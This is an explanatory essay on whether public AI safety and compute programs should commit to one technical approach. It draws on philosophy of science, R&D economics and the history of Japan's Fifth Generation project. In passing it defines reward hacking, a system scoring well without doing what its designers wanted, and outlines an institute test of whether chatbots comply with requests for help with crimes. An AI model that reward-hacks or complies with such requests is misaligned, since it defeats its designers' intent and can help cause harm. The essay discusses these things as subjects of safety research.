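# Should public AI safety and compute programs commit to a technical paradigm?

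## What does it mean for a public program to commit to a technical paradigm?

Governments now fund research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) and buy computing capacity for researchers to share. In both cases, an official with a fixed budget has to decide how firmly to commit the money to one technical approach. She can put it all into the approach that looks best or split it among several. She can also announce a goal and a test without naming an approach, and pay whoever passes. Governments faced this choice before today's AI. Japan's bet its Fifth Generation computer project on logic programming in the 1980s, and the planners of the Pentagon's Strategic Computing program, the American supersonic airliner and tokamak fusion research also bet on particular technologies.

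A commitment here means a choice that makes it hard to switch later. How much a choice commits a program depends on what the official has fixed, which takes some vocabulary to describe.

### The institutions and the technology

A safety institute is a government body that evaluates advanced AI systems and does or funds research on their risks. Britain's AI Security Institute dates from November 2023. Its staff test the most advanced models, brief policymakers on the results and study ways to reduce the risks, according to its *Our Research Agenda*. Shared compute is publicly funded computing capacity that researchers from many institutions can use. The American example is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, whose pilot has supported more than 800 research projects since 2024, according to the US National Science Foundation (NSF).

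Most of the AI in question is deep learning. A deep learning system is a large network of simple arithmetic units arranged in layers, and the strength of each connection between units is called a weight. Engineers train the network by running examples through it, measuring how far its output is from the output they wanted, and repeatedly adjusting each weight slightly to reduce the error. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn first by predicting the next piece of a text. Because nobody writes rules for a network's behavior, its builders can print out every number in it and still not know why it gave a particular answer, and much safety research starts from that fact.

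Most current language models use the transformer, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. For each piece of a text, the network computes how relevant the other available pieces are and blends in information from them accordingly. In training it can do this for all the pieces at once, which suits accelerators, chips that specialize in the arithmetic AI models need (most often graphics processing units, or GPUs). Accelerators are therefore excellent for deep learning but may be poor for a method whose steps have to run one after another.

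### Paradigms in science and engineering

The word "paradigm" got its present meaning from Kuhn (1962). *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* applied it to recognized achievements that for a time supply "model problems and solutions to a community of practitioners". One of Kuhn's examples is the study of electricity, which in the early eighteenth century had almost as many views of its subject as it had important experimenters. One school thought electricity was a fluid. Their theory did not explain much of what was then known about attraction and repulsion well, but it gave them the idea of trying to bottle electricity, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin then won over most of the field by explaining how the jar worked. Electricians could stop arguing about fundamentals, agree on which experiments were worth doing, and build special equipment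 for them. Kuhn writes that people who cling to the older views in such cases are "simply read out of the profession".

Kuhn used the word "paradigm" loosely, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* distinguishes a narrow sense from a broad one. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is an exemplar, a concrete piece of work that others copy and judge their own work against. In the broad sense, it is everything a research community shares, including theories, instruments, techniques and values. Public budgets affect paradigms in the broad sense, so "technical paradigm" here means a shared set of problems, methods and standards of success that guides work in a field.

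The economist Giovanni Dosi applied the idea to engineering in 1982. Martinelli's *An emerging paradigm or just another trajectory?* quotes the definition of a technological paradigm as a model and a pattern for solving selected technological problems, based on selected scientific principles and selected materials. A paradigm therefore narrows the search for solutions, and it also sets the criteria for judging them. *Capabilities Accumulation and Development* (Dosi and Yu, 2018) gives the example of electronic components. When these were vacuum valves, engineers worried about heat loss and the state of the vacuum. Once solid-state components appeared, heat loss mattered less and miniaturization became very important. Officials who had scored proposals on vacuum quality would have excluded the transistor without ever naming an approach, so a program that specifies only a test may still favor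 one paradigm.

A paradigm is broader than an architecture, which is a particular design within it. A paradigm may or may not settle on one dominant design. Dosi and Yu observe that drug companies share a knowledge base and a way of searching, yet two molecules aimed at the same disease may have quite different structures. A new generation of machines also doesn't necessarily bring a new paradigm. Martinelli traced citations among 6,214 patents on telephone switching from 1924 to 2003, which covered seven generations of technology. Engineers could use the same rules of thumb across several of those generations, and Martinelli dates the emergence of a new paradigm to the mid-1990s. Deciding whether a change amounts to a new paradigm takes judgment. Dosi and Yu concede that one does not always see a clear-cut revolution, and specialists could reasonably disagree about whether some future rival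 to the transformer was a new architecture or a new paradigm.

### Four levels at which a program can commit

An agnostic program fixes the goal and the test of success but leaves the technical approach open. In practice, a program is agnostic about particular choices, which fall into four levels. Fusion is a useful comparison because its levels are easy to tell apart. One fusion design, the tokamak, is a doughnut-shaped chamber that uses magnets to hold hot, electrically charged gas in place.

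| Level | What the program fixes | Example in AI | Example in fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The result it wants | Evidence that a system is safe to release | Electricity from fusion |
| Paradigm | Shared problems, methods and standards | Deep learning | Magnetic confinement |
| Architecture | One design within the paradigm | The transformer | The tokamak |
| Supplier | Who provides the system or equipment | One AI developer or chip maker | One laboratory or contractor |

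One test from Britain's AI Security Institute is open to any supplier but much less open to different kinds of system. The institute's researchers wrote questions that ask for help with crimes, reworded them to make a large dataset, and ran the dataset across a variety of models. A language model then graded each reply as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The researchers can put the same questions to any company's chatbot. But the institute notes that the test uses only text, covers one exchange at a time, and measures only whether the model complies. A system that plans or controls machinery without conversing could not take it. Strictly speaking, the commitment is to systems that answer in prose, which at present means deep learning, though a chatbot built on some other principle would also qualify.

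The commitment is also weak, because the institute plans to add tests of audio, images and video and could easily drop the old dataset. Calling a program "committed" or "agnostic" therefore leaves out a lot, even when the level is specified.

### How strong is a commitment?

Four measures capture most of a program's commitment to a paradigm. Officials probably most often overlook the program's share of the field's money, because their own accounts don't show it. Suppose everyone working on a problem spends a total of $1 billion a year. A small agency that puts its entire $20 million budget into one method directs only 2% of the field's spending. A ministry that spends $600 million of its $800 million budget on one method directs 60% of the field's spending to that method, even though a quarter of its own money goes elsewhere. The STEPS Centre's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*,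 a summary of Dosi's paper, includes institutions among the influences on the direction of technical change, and a funder of that size would be one such influence.

Commitment also depends on duration. A one-year grant and a ten-year program may name the same method, but only the ten-year program will persuade a student to build a career on it.

It is easy to misjudge how hard a commitment would be to reverse. The difficulty depends on what a change would involve from now on: replacement equipment, retraining, penalties on contracts, years of delay, and the embarrassment of a minister who promised results in public. Money already spent doesn't count, because it is gone whichever way the official decides. By this measure, a commitment to a general-purpose computer is much easier to reverse than a commitment to a machine with only one use.

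The last part of commitment is how a program treats rival approaches. It may exclude them by rule, such as by accepting only proposals that use a named method. It may also exclude them without a rule, by providing equipment or using tests that don't work for them. In Kuhn's account, scientists who held to an old paradigm lost their place in the profession without any government involvement.

These measures can vary independently. A small grant can be exclusive, brief and cheap to abandon, while a national computing center can last a decade, be very expensive to replace and still be open to anyone whose software runs on it. Combining the measures into one score would hide the differences officials most need to see.

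### The main families of safety research

A safety institute usually commits to a paradigm by choosing a research agenda, which is a list of questions and methods. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces much of the technical work on AI safety to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The five problems in that paper include reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and supervising a system whose work people cannot fully check. The field has since grown well beyond that list.

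Evaluation measures what a system can do and what it tends to do, including when testers try to make it misbehave. Interpretability research examines a network's internals to work out how it arrives at its outputs. Scalable oversight research seeks ways for people to judge a stronger system's answers when they could not have produced those answers themselves, for example by having two AI systems argue opposite sides. Formal verification aims for a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system satisfies a written specification. Theoretical work, including agent foundations, studies goals, decisions and agency in the abstract, in the hope of finding results that hold for any sufficiently capable system.

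The families depend on deep learning to very different degrees. Most current interpretability work requires a neural network to study, whereas a theorem about agents might still apply if every method now in use were replaced. An institute that picks an agenda may therefore commit to a paradigm for AI without ever discussing one.

### Does alignment have a paradigm?

Much of this research serves alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. People in the field often call alignment "pre-paradigmatic". Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* uses the term to mean that a field has no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods, but adds that alignment researchers roughly agree on the cluster of problems for which they want a paradigm. A participant in *Conversation about paradigms* doubted that people who use the term share any precise model behind it, and suspected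 that most of them have not read Kuhn.

The two sides have argued most concretely about interpretability. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, holds that the study of mechanisms inside networks never lacked a paradigm, because it took almost all its concepts, methods and standards from neuroscience. For instance, researchers look for the inputs that most excite a given unit, as vision researchers did with neurons in 1959. Sharkey also sees a crisis of the sort Kuhn described, which arose when researchers who had hoped to read networks unit by unit found units that respond to several unrelated things. One hypothesis was that networks represent more features than they have units. A 2022 paper explored it in depth and prompted researchers to look for ways to separate the overlapping features. Sharkey thinks the resulting methods are now in a crisis of their own.

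*Mech interp lacks good paradigms* takes the other side and borrows a thought experiment from neuroscience. Engineers understand a microprocessor at every level, but applying the usual tools to one, by knocking out parts to see what changes, would not reveal how it works. If the tools fail on a microprocessor, there is little reason to trust them on systems that are not yet understood.

These two positions don't obviously conflict. Sharkey grants that the field could well count as pre-paradigmatic if viewed as a branch of machine learning, but he calls the question subjective and is unsure it matters much in practice. One commenter asked what else he would call a field with no "remotely satisfactory paradigm". The real disagreement seems to be over whether interpretability's shared methods are any good. For a public funder, that matters more than whether the field has shared methods.

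Researchers also disagree about what should count as success, and this disagreement is harder to dismiss because a shared standard is part of what makes a paradigm. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues against judging interpretability by measurable results on safety tasks, because any method that scores well enough would be kept, whether or not it had produced any understanding. Two institutes with the same staff and tools could adopt opposite standards and fund quite different work.

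There is also evidence of convergence. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* sorts the field's notable events by type and finds that foundations and strategy fell from 67% of them in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. Kuhn's electricians converged because one school explained something the others could not. In AI safety, money and employment may account for part of the shift, since the same study finds activity concentrating around a handful of players, with the AI company Anthropic the most connected. *What just happened?*, a hostile history of the period, describes a "partial paradigm shift" toward empirical work and calls the resulting paradigm a failure because it helped the leading companies build more powerful systems in the name of safety. That verdict is contestable, but counting who works on what cannot refute it.

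Some of the dispute is about the goal itself. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects that alignment presumes a stable and identifiable set of human values, which may not exist. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds that many researchers would accept a broad definition of their field, as the effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI, yet often treat work that fits this definition as marginal. Where officials draw the boundaries of the field affects which research gets priority, even before they consider methods.

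Even a mature paradigm might not give a government what it wants. Kuhn argues that a shared paradigm gives researchers a criterion for choosing problems they can assume have solutions. Pressing problems, such as a cure for cancer, are often "not puzzles at all" in his sense, because they may have no solution. An institute exists to serve a need from outside the science, and it could end up funding work on elegant, solvable puzzles that does not meet that need.

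Alignment has no settled approach, so an official can commit only to one of its competing schools. Kuhn allows that each such school in a young science has "something much like a paradigm", and his account of early electrical research suggests that committing to one can help research. The Leyden jar came from people who held a partial theory, and he doubts that anyone exploring at random would have found it. He cites Francis Bacon's maxim that truth comes more readily out of error than out of confusion. However, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that high stakes, in a field whose frameworks are hard to compare, tend to "reward premature consensus". The history of electricity does not really contradict this warning, because individual researchers were committed while the field as a whole was not, and the other schools adopted Franklin's theory only after he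 had explained the jar. A funder with most of the field's money could bring about the same convergence through its budget alone, before any school's results justified it.

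## When does backing one approach beat backing several?

Whether committing early to one approach is a mistake depends on how much each approach costs to try and how much we learn from trying it. Economists at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the US Air Force, studied this problem in the 1950s, when aircraft and radars often turned out quite different from what was planned. *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (Klein, 1962) drew on about fifty case studies. Of six fighter planes, four ended up with a different engine than planned, five needed extensive changes to the airframe, and only one had both the equipment and the role its planners intended. The radars used principles engineers had understood since the war, yet in ten of twelve programs the developers spent several times as much after the first full-scale test as before it.

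Klein concedes that the cases were not a statistical sample, and military projects are often unusually ambitious. But the cases show that a planner can compare two designs carefully and still rely on bad information.

### When trials are cheap

Parallel funding means paying for several approaches to the same goal at once. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) thought the case for it was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, did not know which design was best, and could build prototypes for a small fraction of the cost of the whole system.

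*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reworks a numerical example from Nelson's better-known paper of 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the design is good and needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, and a 60% chance that it is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected cost in millions is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100, or $90 million. With two, the Air Force has to finish a poor design only if both are poor, which has a probability of 0.6², or 36%. The expected cost is then 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100, or $88 million. The second prototype therefore lowers the expected cost by $2 million, even though the Air Force will discard one of the two.

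Whether another prototype saves money depends on its price. A second one cuts the expected cost of finishing the plane by $12 million, so it is worth buying at $10 million but not at $15 million. A third cuts it by only another $7.2 million, so at $10 million it is worth buying only if the Air Force would pay to have the plane sooner. If each month of delay costs $1 million, as Nelson supposed, three prototypes are the best choice.

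| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay at $1 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Up to three in turn | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

Scherer points out that Nelson left out the option in the last row, in which the Air Force builds one prototype and starts a second only if the first is poor. This is the cheapest plan but also the slowest, so it is the best choice only if a month of delay costs less than about half a million dollars. Plans can also combine parallel and sequential trials. In Scherer's simulations of projects with a 1% chance of success each, spreading the trials over two periods was much more profitable than running them all at once, but adding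 a third and fourth period increased profit only a little.

The fighter program needs only one winner. In other fields, a few successes are worth far more than the rest. Scherer notes that the top tenth of innovations brought in 48% to 93% of the profits, depending on the sample. He modeled this as random dart throws at a board with 100 payoffs, most small and a few very large. The average payoff was about $7,000. When a throw cost $4,000 or less, it paid to throw at least 100 darts. When a throw cost nearly as much as the average payoff, the best number was between 15 and 40.

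All of this assumes an early trial is informative. Klein considers a project in which nobody can improve on the first estimates without spending the full $100 million. In that case, the planner might as well back whichever design looks best at the start, unless he can afford to finish two as insurance.

The atomic bomb is probably the most famous case of parallel funding. In 1942 American officials were supporting five methods of producing the material for it, and expected each to cost about $100 million. According to Scherer, the ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favorites in December 1941, but they proved intractable, and officials canceled the production plant less than a year later. If officials had committed to one favorite in 1941, they could easily have chosen the centrifuge. Few programs have a wartime budget, though, and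 the example is little help in deciding how to spend a small one.

### Approaches that fail together

Suppose four approaches each have a 30% chance of success, independent of one another. The chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 76%.

Now suppose that all four rest on the same assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each approach independently has a 60% chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each approach still has a 30% chance of success overall, so a reviewer who scored the proposals one by one would notice no difference. But the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁴), or about 49%.

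Adding more approaches of the same kind barely helps, because the overall chance of success can't exceed 50% however many the funder backs. Two approaches that fail independently would reach 51%. It can even make sense to replace a good project with one that is much less likely to succeed. If the funder replaces one of the four related approaches with an independent one that has a 10% chance, the overall chance rises to 52%. The swap raises the overall chance as long as the new approach's own chance is above about 4%.

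Backing several approaches protects a program only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. Scherer warns that trials may be correlated when a single organization runs them all and favors certain broad technical approaches. For instance, four research groups might use different methods to look for meaningful features inside a neural network, and all fail because the network doesn't break down into features of that kind. A funder would detect such shared risks better by asking, for each pair of projects, what discovery would make both fail than by counting grants.

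### When splitting the money wastes it

The four approaches in that example all had full funding. A program with a fixed budget has to divide it among the approaches it backs, and an approach that gets a quarter of the money it needs may have much less than a quarter of the chance of success it would have with full funding. A laboratory has to buy certain equipment before it can do anything, and scarce experts may be useless if they are spread across several teams.

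Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, represents a method's chance of success as an S-shaped function of the number of people working on it. The chance rises slowly until the method has a critical mass of people, then faster, then slowly again as it nears its maximum. If x is the fraction of full staffing that a method receives, it has 3x² − 2x³ of its maximum chance of success. With half its full staff, a method has half its maximum chance, but with a quarter it has only 16%.

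Suppose that each of four independent approaches has a 30% chance of success with $100 million, and that the same curve applies to money. The table shows the chance that at least one approach succeeds when the program divides its budget equally.

| Total budget | One approach | Two approaches | Four approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 30% | 28% | 17% |
| $200 million | 30% | 51% | 48% |
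| $400 million | 30% | 51% | 76% |

Backing one of two equally promising approaches beats splitting the money evenly until the budget reaches about $106 million, which is roughly enough to fund one approach in full. Kitcher finds a similar threshold in a slightly different calculation, where at most one method can succeed. He concludes that everyone should work on the better method if it could use the entire workforce.

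The answer changes if the first few workers raise a method's chance of success the most and each later one adds less. For this case, Kitcher derives the best share of the workforce for the better method as ½ + ln(p₁/p₂)/2kN. Here p₁ and p₂ are the better and worse methods' maximum chances of success, N is the number of workers, and k measures how quickly a method's chance rises as workers are added. Suppose one method has three times the maximum chance of the other, and the whole workforce could bring either to 86% of its maximum. Then 77% of the workers should use the better method and 23% the other. This pattern may fit two mathematicians with a small grant, but it doesn't fit building a reactor, which produces nothing when half finished.

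Concentration also lets people learn by doing. If the cost of a machine falls by 20% each time its makers double the number they have built, the sixteenth machine of a single design costs 41% as much as the first. If they build eight each of two designs, the eighth of each costs 51% as much as the first. A common standard similarly becomes more useful as more people adopt it. *Path Dependence*, a survey of the economics, gives the example of railway gauges, where a railway benefits more from a gauge if more of its connecting lines use it.

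### How an early lead becomes permanent

The benefits of experience and common standards are examples of what economists call increasing returns, where each person who adopts a technology makes it more attractive to the next. Increasing returns are a good reason to commit to one technology, but they also make it hard to abandon. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that they can lock an economy into a technology that may not be the best available.

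A simple version of the model has two technologies, A and B, and two kinds of buyer who arrive in random order. Suppose the first kind values A at 10 points and B at 8, the second kind has the opposite tastes, and each sale of a technology adds 0.1 points to its value for all later buyers. At first all buyers choose their favorite. But because they arrive at random, one technology will eventually pull well ahead. Once A leads by more than 20 sales, its lead is worth more than the 2 points by which some buyers prefer B, so they choose A as well, and A wins every sale from then on.

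A may be the worse technology in the long run. B might have improved faster with use, but nobody will use it enough to find out. A subsidy for B could have worked early on, but it soon becomes very expensive. Winning back the buyers who prefer B takes a subsidy of a little over 0.2 points when A leads by 22 sales, and more than 18 points when A leads by 200. Arthur adds that buyers' expectations about what others will choose can make the problem worse.

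The standard example is nuclear power. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water to carry heat away from the fuel and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Its main rivals used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or graphite with a gas as the coolant. In the early years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring Light Water*. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) starts from light water's reputation as an inferior technology and attributes its success largely to the US Navy, which adopted it early and developed it intensively for submarines. Electricity companies didn't need a compact reactor as submarines did, but by the time they were ready to buy, American manufacturers had years of experience with light water, and they gained more with every order.

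Central control doesn't remove the risk of locking in a worse technology. Cowan's thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, models an authority that uses one technology in each period, and each technology improves with use. When the authority tries the technology that currently looks worse, it gives up some benefit now for information that may help later. If the better technology has a few bad results at the start, even a perfectly rational authority may abandon it for good. A planner can at least pay for experiments that no single buyer would.

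The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of lock-in claims, accept that accidents of history can influence which technology wins, but doubt that people often stay with one they would be better off abandoning. They argue that if a rival was better by more than the cost of switching, somebody could make money by arranging the switch, for example by renting out the new machines cheaply until enough people used them. They also point out that a choice that looks bad in hindsight may have been reasonable given what people knew at the time.

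The light-water case is vulnerable to this criticism. Nobody has built gas-cooled reactors in similar numbers, so we can only guess how good they would have become. Britain persisted with gas, often with poor results. The government's electricity board ordered the Dungeness B station in 1965, and the station first produced power in 1983. The evidence that the Navy influenced the outcome seems much stronger than the evidence that it chose an inferior reactor.

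Liebowitz and Margolis's argument is weaker, however, when applied to public programs. An investor can profit from replacing a bad technology only if customers are free to buy something else, and a ministry that is the only customer can refuse to switch. *Entrapment in Large Technology Systems*, a study of a British plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, argues that close relations between producers and the state can reinforce lock-in by preventing markets and democratic processes from working properly. It also argues that nobody would invest in such risky technologies without financial and political commitments. It recommends paying much more attention to keeping decisions reversible.

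### How researchers divide themselves

Public programs rarely employ everyone in a field, so a funder also needs to know what researchers would do without its direction. Kitcher imagines a community of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They agree that X-ray images are more likely to reveal it than guesswork with toy models. Since they are rational, they all use X-rays, and they still haven't found the structure.

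In a neighboring country, the chemists care only about winning the prize for the discovery. Chemists who use a crowded method must share its chance of winning, so some switch to the models. If each method's chance of success rises quickly with effort and neither is hopeless, the chemists end up divided roughly in proportion to the methods' prospects. Kitcher concludes that ambition can sometimes bring a community close to the division a wise planner would have chosen.

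Ambition may not divide researchers well among methods when a method needs a critical mass. A single chemist who switches to a method nobody else uses achieves almost nothing, so in a large community everyone may stay with the popular method even though a different division would be better. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can solve this by moving a whole group at once. A public funder can do the same on a larger scale, which is probably the best argument for spending public money on unfashionable approaches.

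The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied how communication affects a community's choices. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains his models using the example of doctors choosing between two drugs. The old drug works 50% of the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors can't rule out that it works only 49.9% of the time. Each doctor prescribes the drug she thinks is better, then uses the rules of probability to update her beliefs based on her own results and those of the colleagues she talks to. If every doctor gives up on the new drug, nobody collects any more data on it, so the mistake is permanent.

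In Zollman's model, doctors arranged in a ring, each talking to only two others, are more likely to settle on the better drug than doctors who all talk to one another. In the ring, an unlucky run of results for the better drug discourages only a few doctors, and the rest keep testing it. This doesn't by itself show that a funder should keep its research teams apart.

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with a much wider range of settings and found that isolation helps only when the problem is hard. With ten doctors who each treat 1,000 patients in a round, the ring's advantage is under 2% if the new drug works 51% of the time, and disappears at 52.5%. Larger groups also gain little from isolation. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1% drug, the ring reached the right answer in every run and the fully connected group did so in 99.12% of runs, but the ring took an average of 1,977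 rounds, compared with 20 for the connected group.

A weaker conclusion does hold across the models: a community needs to keep testing more than one option for a while before it converges. Zollman calls this transient diversity. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many of the known ways to improve a team's solutions work by increasing transient diversity. But there can be too much of it. If the doctors start with extreme beliefs and hear little from one another, they may never agree, and some will keep prescribing the worse drug.

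Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than ignoring good data. Some researchers can keep testing a less promising theory out of stubbornness or curiosity, and the field can demand more evidence before it accepts or rejects a theory. A funder can pay for the continued testing and insist on the extra evidence while everyone still shares results. The models are too simple to show how many approaches to fund, or for how long.

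### Conditions for commitment and for variety

A program has good reason to commit to one approach when:

- its budget would barely bring one approach to the scale at which it produces results;
- a trial costs nearly as much as the finished project, or reveals little until the end;
- costs fall steeply with experience, or users gain a lot from a common standard;
- other funders are already supporting the rivals.

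It has good reason to back several when:

- early estimates are poor and a cheap trial would improve them;
- the approaches would fail for different reasons;
- success is valuable enough, or delay costly enough, to justify paying for the losers;
- the program supplies so much of the field's money that an approach it rejects will probably die;
- switching later would be expensive.

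## What came of Japan's commitment to logic programming?

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) ran the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project from 1982 to 1993. The project aimed to build a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence, in which many processors would work at once on problems stated in logic. MITI and Japanese computer companies founded a research center in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT). The companies lent ICOT their researchers for a few years at a time and did much of the work under contract.

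MITI deliberated at length before choosing logic programming. From 1979 to 1981 a committee met well over a hundred times, according to a history by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers, relayed in Kahaner (1993), *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*. The committee discussed large databases, powerful workstations and scientific supercomputers as well as machines for logical inference. Japanese computers were by then about as good as foreign ones, and officials wanted to take risks on original research instead of catching up. The committee settled on a parallel machine for processing knowledge, with a logic programming language as the interface between its hardware and software.

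### Why the planners chose logic

In most programming languages, a program is a list of instructions. A logic program is a list of things that are true, and the machine answers questions by working out what follows from them. In Prolog, the best-known logic language, a complete program can be three lines long:

```
parent(hana, ken).
parent(ken, yui).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
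```

The first two lines mean that Hana is a parent of Ken, and Ken of Yui. The third is a rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y who is a parent of Z. If a user asks for Hana's grandchildren, Prolog looks for a child of Hana, finds Ken, looks for a child of Ken, and returns "Yui". The same three lines also give Yui's grandparents, without separate instructions for that question. If Hana had another child, Aki, who was childless, Prolog might try Aki first, find nothing, and go back to try Ken. Programmers call this backtracking, and Prolog does it automatically.

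Facts and rules seemed a natural way to write down the knowledge an AI system would need, and they also seemed to suit parallel machines. Ueda's *Introduction to Guarded Horn Clauses* (1986) points out that a logic program leaves open how the machine should search for an answer. Different processors could therefore follow different branches of the search at the same time, and a large program might have thousands of branches. Haridi and Sundström's *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project* calls the planned language the "link or glue" between the AI applications and the parallel machine. If it worked, people writing theorem provers and engineers designing processors wouldn't need to know much about each other's work. That is a respectable reason to commit a whole project to one paradigm, because a shared language is useful only if everybody uses it.

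The planners wanted a prototype with a thousand processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second. One logical inference is roughly one application of a rule. The target was clear and ambitious, but it applied only within the logic programming paradigm, since a conventional AI program on a conventional computer makes no logical inferences to count. ICOT could therefore hit the target without finding out whether logic was a good way to build AI.

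| Stage | Fiscal years | Purpose | Budget in yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–84 | Basic technologies | About 8 billion |
| Intermediate | 1985–88 | Small and medium subsystems | About 22 billion |
| Final | 1989–91 | A complete prototype | About 21 billion |
| Extension | 1992 | Evaluation and improvement | 3.6 billion |

The Fifth Generation project cost about 54 billion yen, which *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) converts to $417 million. MITI paid all of it and had to negotiate each year's budget with the Ministry of Finance. But the project's stages progressed from parts to subsystems to a whole machine, and none was meant to compare logic programming with another approach.

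The project was a small part of Japanese computing. In fiscal 1991 it spent 7.2 billion yen and employed 90 people at ICOT and 500 at the companies, according to *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994). The electronics and communications equipment industry had spent about 2,150 billion yen on research and development the year before. ICOT must have accounted for a far larger share of spending on logic programming, so its choices mattered much more to that field than to the computer industry.

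### The change of language

ICOT began with Prolog. Its engineers built a workstation for an extended version of the language and wrote the workstation's entire operating system in it. They then ran into what Furukawa calls a serious problem inherent to Prolog, its lack of concurrency. The language gave programmers no way to describe several processes that run at the same time, wait for one another and exchange data.

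A logic program can run in parallel without any such description, but the project also needed an operating system to share out work among a thousand processors, and an operating system consists largely of processes exchanging messages. Ueda (2018), in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency*, confirms that ICOT needed a language powerful enough to write one. Backtracking complicates this exchange because if a process sends a message and later backtracks past that point, every process that acted on the message has to undo its work too.

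Ehud Shapiro, a computer scientist from the Weizmann Institute in Israel, developed a language without backtracking while visiting ICOT. Each rule in such a language starts with a test, called a guard. Once the machine finds a rule whose guard succeeds, it commits to that rule and never tries the others. If the data for a guard has not arrived, the process waits. Ueda, then at ICOT, designed a simpler language on the same principle, Guarded Horn Clauses, and ICOT made it the core of its own language, KL1.

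Committing to the first rule that passes makes processes easier to coordinate, but it gives up much of what made the three-line program attractive. If the machine commits to Aki as Hana's child, it never finds Yui. Ueda gives the example of a two-line program that joins two lists. In Prolog, the program also runs backwards and finds all six ways to split a list of five items in two. The equivalent program in Guarded Horn Clauses can join lists, but it waits forever if a user asks it to split one. A version rewritten for splitting finds only one of the six answers, chosen arbitrarily. Programmers could still write searches by hand, and Ueda reported that ICOT could translate some Prolog searches automatically. He thought of Prolog as a higher-level language that could run on top of the new one.

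The change greatly helped the engineers. Once KL1 existed, one group could build hardware for it while another wrote software in it, and Furukawa considers Guarded Horn Clauses the most important achievement for the project's success. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), a history of the language, argues that departing from Prolog lost an essential part of its elegance and functionality, and arguably reduced the project's impact. Takashi Chikayama of ICOT conceded something similar at the time, writing in *Parallel Basic Software* (1994) that giving up automatic search left KL1 at a lower level than Prolog, which widened the gap between the language and what applications needed. ICOT had to extend a theorem prover to fill that gap.

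Researchers elsewhere kept Prolog and made it parallel. A Swedish institute and its partners built systems that explored alternative branches at the same time, and a group at the University of Texas ran the steps within a branch in parallel. Both supported full Prolog. But these groups were making programs run faster on many processors, whereas ICOT was writing an operating system for them, so their work does not show that ICOT chose badly. Wolfgang Bibel, a German specialist in automated reasoning, thought KL1 was the best compromise available when ICOT designed it. ICOT was evidently willing to change its language within a few years when the first one didn't work, but it never reconsidered logic programming itself, which Ueda's 2018 account describes as the project's "central working hypothesis".

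### Machines built for one language

ICOT and the companies built five models of the Parallel Inference Machine (PIM) to try out different hardware designs. The largest, PIM/p, could have 512 processors. Two others could have 256 each and the remaining two 16 each, according to ICOT's *Outline of 5 modules of PIM*. Together, the five could have slightly more than a thousand. The machines had special instructions for common operations in KL1.

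An ICOT information sheet, *What is PIM?*, gives the speed of one processor as 300,000 to 600,000 steps per second and that of a full PIM/p, with 512 processors, as about 250 million. These steps are KL1's counterpart to logical inferences, so ICOT reached the lower part of its target speed range. But the benchmark was joining lists, and the full machine's speed works out to about 490,000 steps per second per processor, which assumes that the processors lose hardly any time to communication.

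The theorem prover is better evidence that the parallel machine worked. A theorem prover searches a tree of possible proofs that branches unpredictably, so the programmer can't divide the work among processors beforehand. In late 1991 ICOT's prover divided the work as it ran, and its speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors. Uchida adds that the programmers finished the prover surprisingly quickly. A later version solved some open problems in quasigroup theory, a branch of algebra. These results were close to what the planners had hoped for, although theorem proving is about as favorable an application for a logic machine as anyone could choose.

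The trouble was that ordinary processors were improving very fast. In November 1993 ICOT released a version of KL1 for ordinary workstations, named KLIC, whose speeds Uchida reports:

| Processor | Inferences per second |
|---|---|
| One PIM/p or PIM/m processor | 0.3–0.6 million |
| Sun SS-10/30 workstation | 2 million |
| DEC AXP workstation | 3.7 million |

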